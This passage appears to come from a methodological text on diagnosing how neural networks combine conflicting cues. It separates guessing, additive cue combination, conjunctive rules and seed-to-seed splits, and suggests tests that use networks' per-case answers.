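Guessing is easy to confuse with an even balance between cues, because in both cases the network's output is close to the point where its answer changes. Conflicts in which one cue is gradually weakened distinguish the two. A network that adds two equally weighted cues will start to follow A as soon as B gets weaker, while one that guesses will stay near 50% until the input no longer looks like a conflict. Runs that guess should also have similar scores. With 200 conflict cases, 95% of such runs would score between about 43% and 57%.

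Scoring the two kinds of conflict case separately, as in the two-bit table, shows whether a network requires both cues. Joshi and colleagues call a cue *necessary* for a label to the extent that changing the cue would change the label, and *sufficient* to the extent that adding it to an example without that label would produce the label. They apply these terms to the true labels, but an experimenter can also apply them to a network's answers. If the network requires both cues before answering 1, each cue is necessary and neither is sufficient. If it uses only A, then A is both necessary and sufficient, and B is neither. If it answers 1 for "A or B", each cue is sufficient and neither is necessary when the other is present.

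A network that adds its cues can imitate a rule requiring both cues if it is also biased towards answering 0. For example, it could answer 1 when A + B − 1.5 is positive. With cues of strength 0 or 1, it then answers 1 only if both are present. But if the experimenter doubles the strength of A and leaves out B, the result is 2 + 0 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the network answers 1, whereas a network that required both cues would still answer 0.

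If a network adds the cues, its output for a conflict case should equal the sum of its outputs for each cue alone, apart from any constant. An experimenter can check this from the outputs alone. In the two-weight network, (1, 0) gives 0.1 and (0, −3) gives −0.9, which sum to −0.8, the output for (1, −3). The network trained on Waterbirds approximately passed this test. The skin-lesion units would fail it because their response to the lesion depends on whether a patch is present.

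**Variation from case to case** appeared in the question-forming networks of Yedetore and colleagues and of Frank and Mathis, whose choices depended on the particular auxiliaries in the sentence. An average over all auxiliaries would not have described their behaviour. A network that adds cues together can also vary in this way if the cues are stronger in some cases than in others, as when the bird fills half of one photograph and a corner of the next. The experimenter can measure the strength of each cue in every case and check whether it predicts the answers. If it doesn't, something else about the cases must be affecting the choice, possibly a third cue.

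A split between runs is visible only with enough seeds. Two runs that guess agree on about half of the conflict cases, whereas two that follow the same rule agree on all of them and two that follow opposite rules disagree on all of them. Qin and colleagues' runs that ended at 0% or 100% had this all-or-none pattern, as did the people in Malhotra and colleagues' colour experiment.

Several explanations can hold at once. For example, half of the runs might follow A consistently while the rest add the cues, and no single test would show both. Apart from training the extra seeds, the tests take little compute compared with training, because they need only the networks' answers to individual cases and some additional test inputs. If experimenters publish those answers and not just their average, others can run most of the comparisons later.
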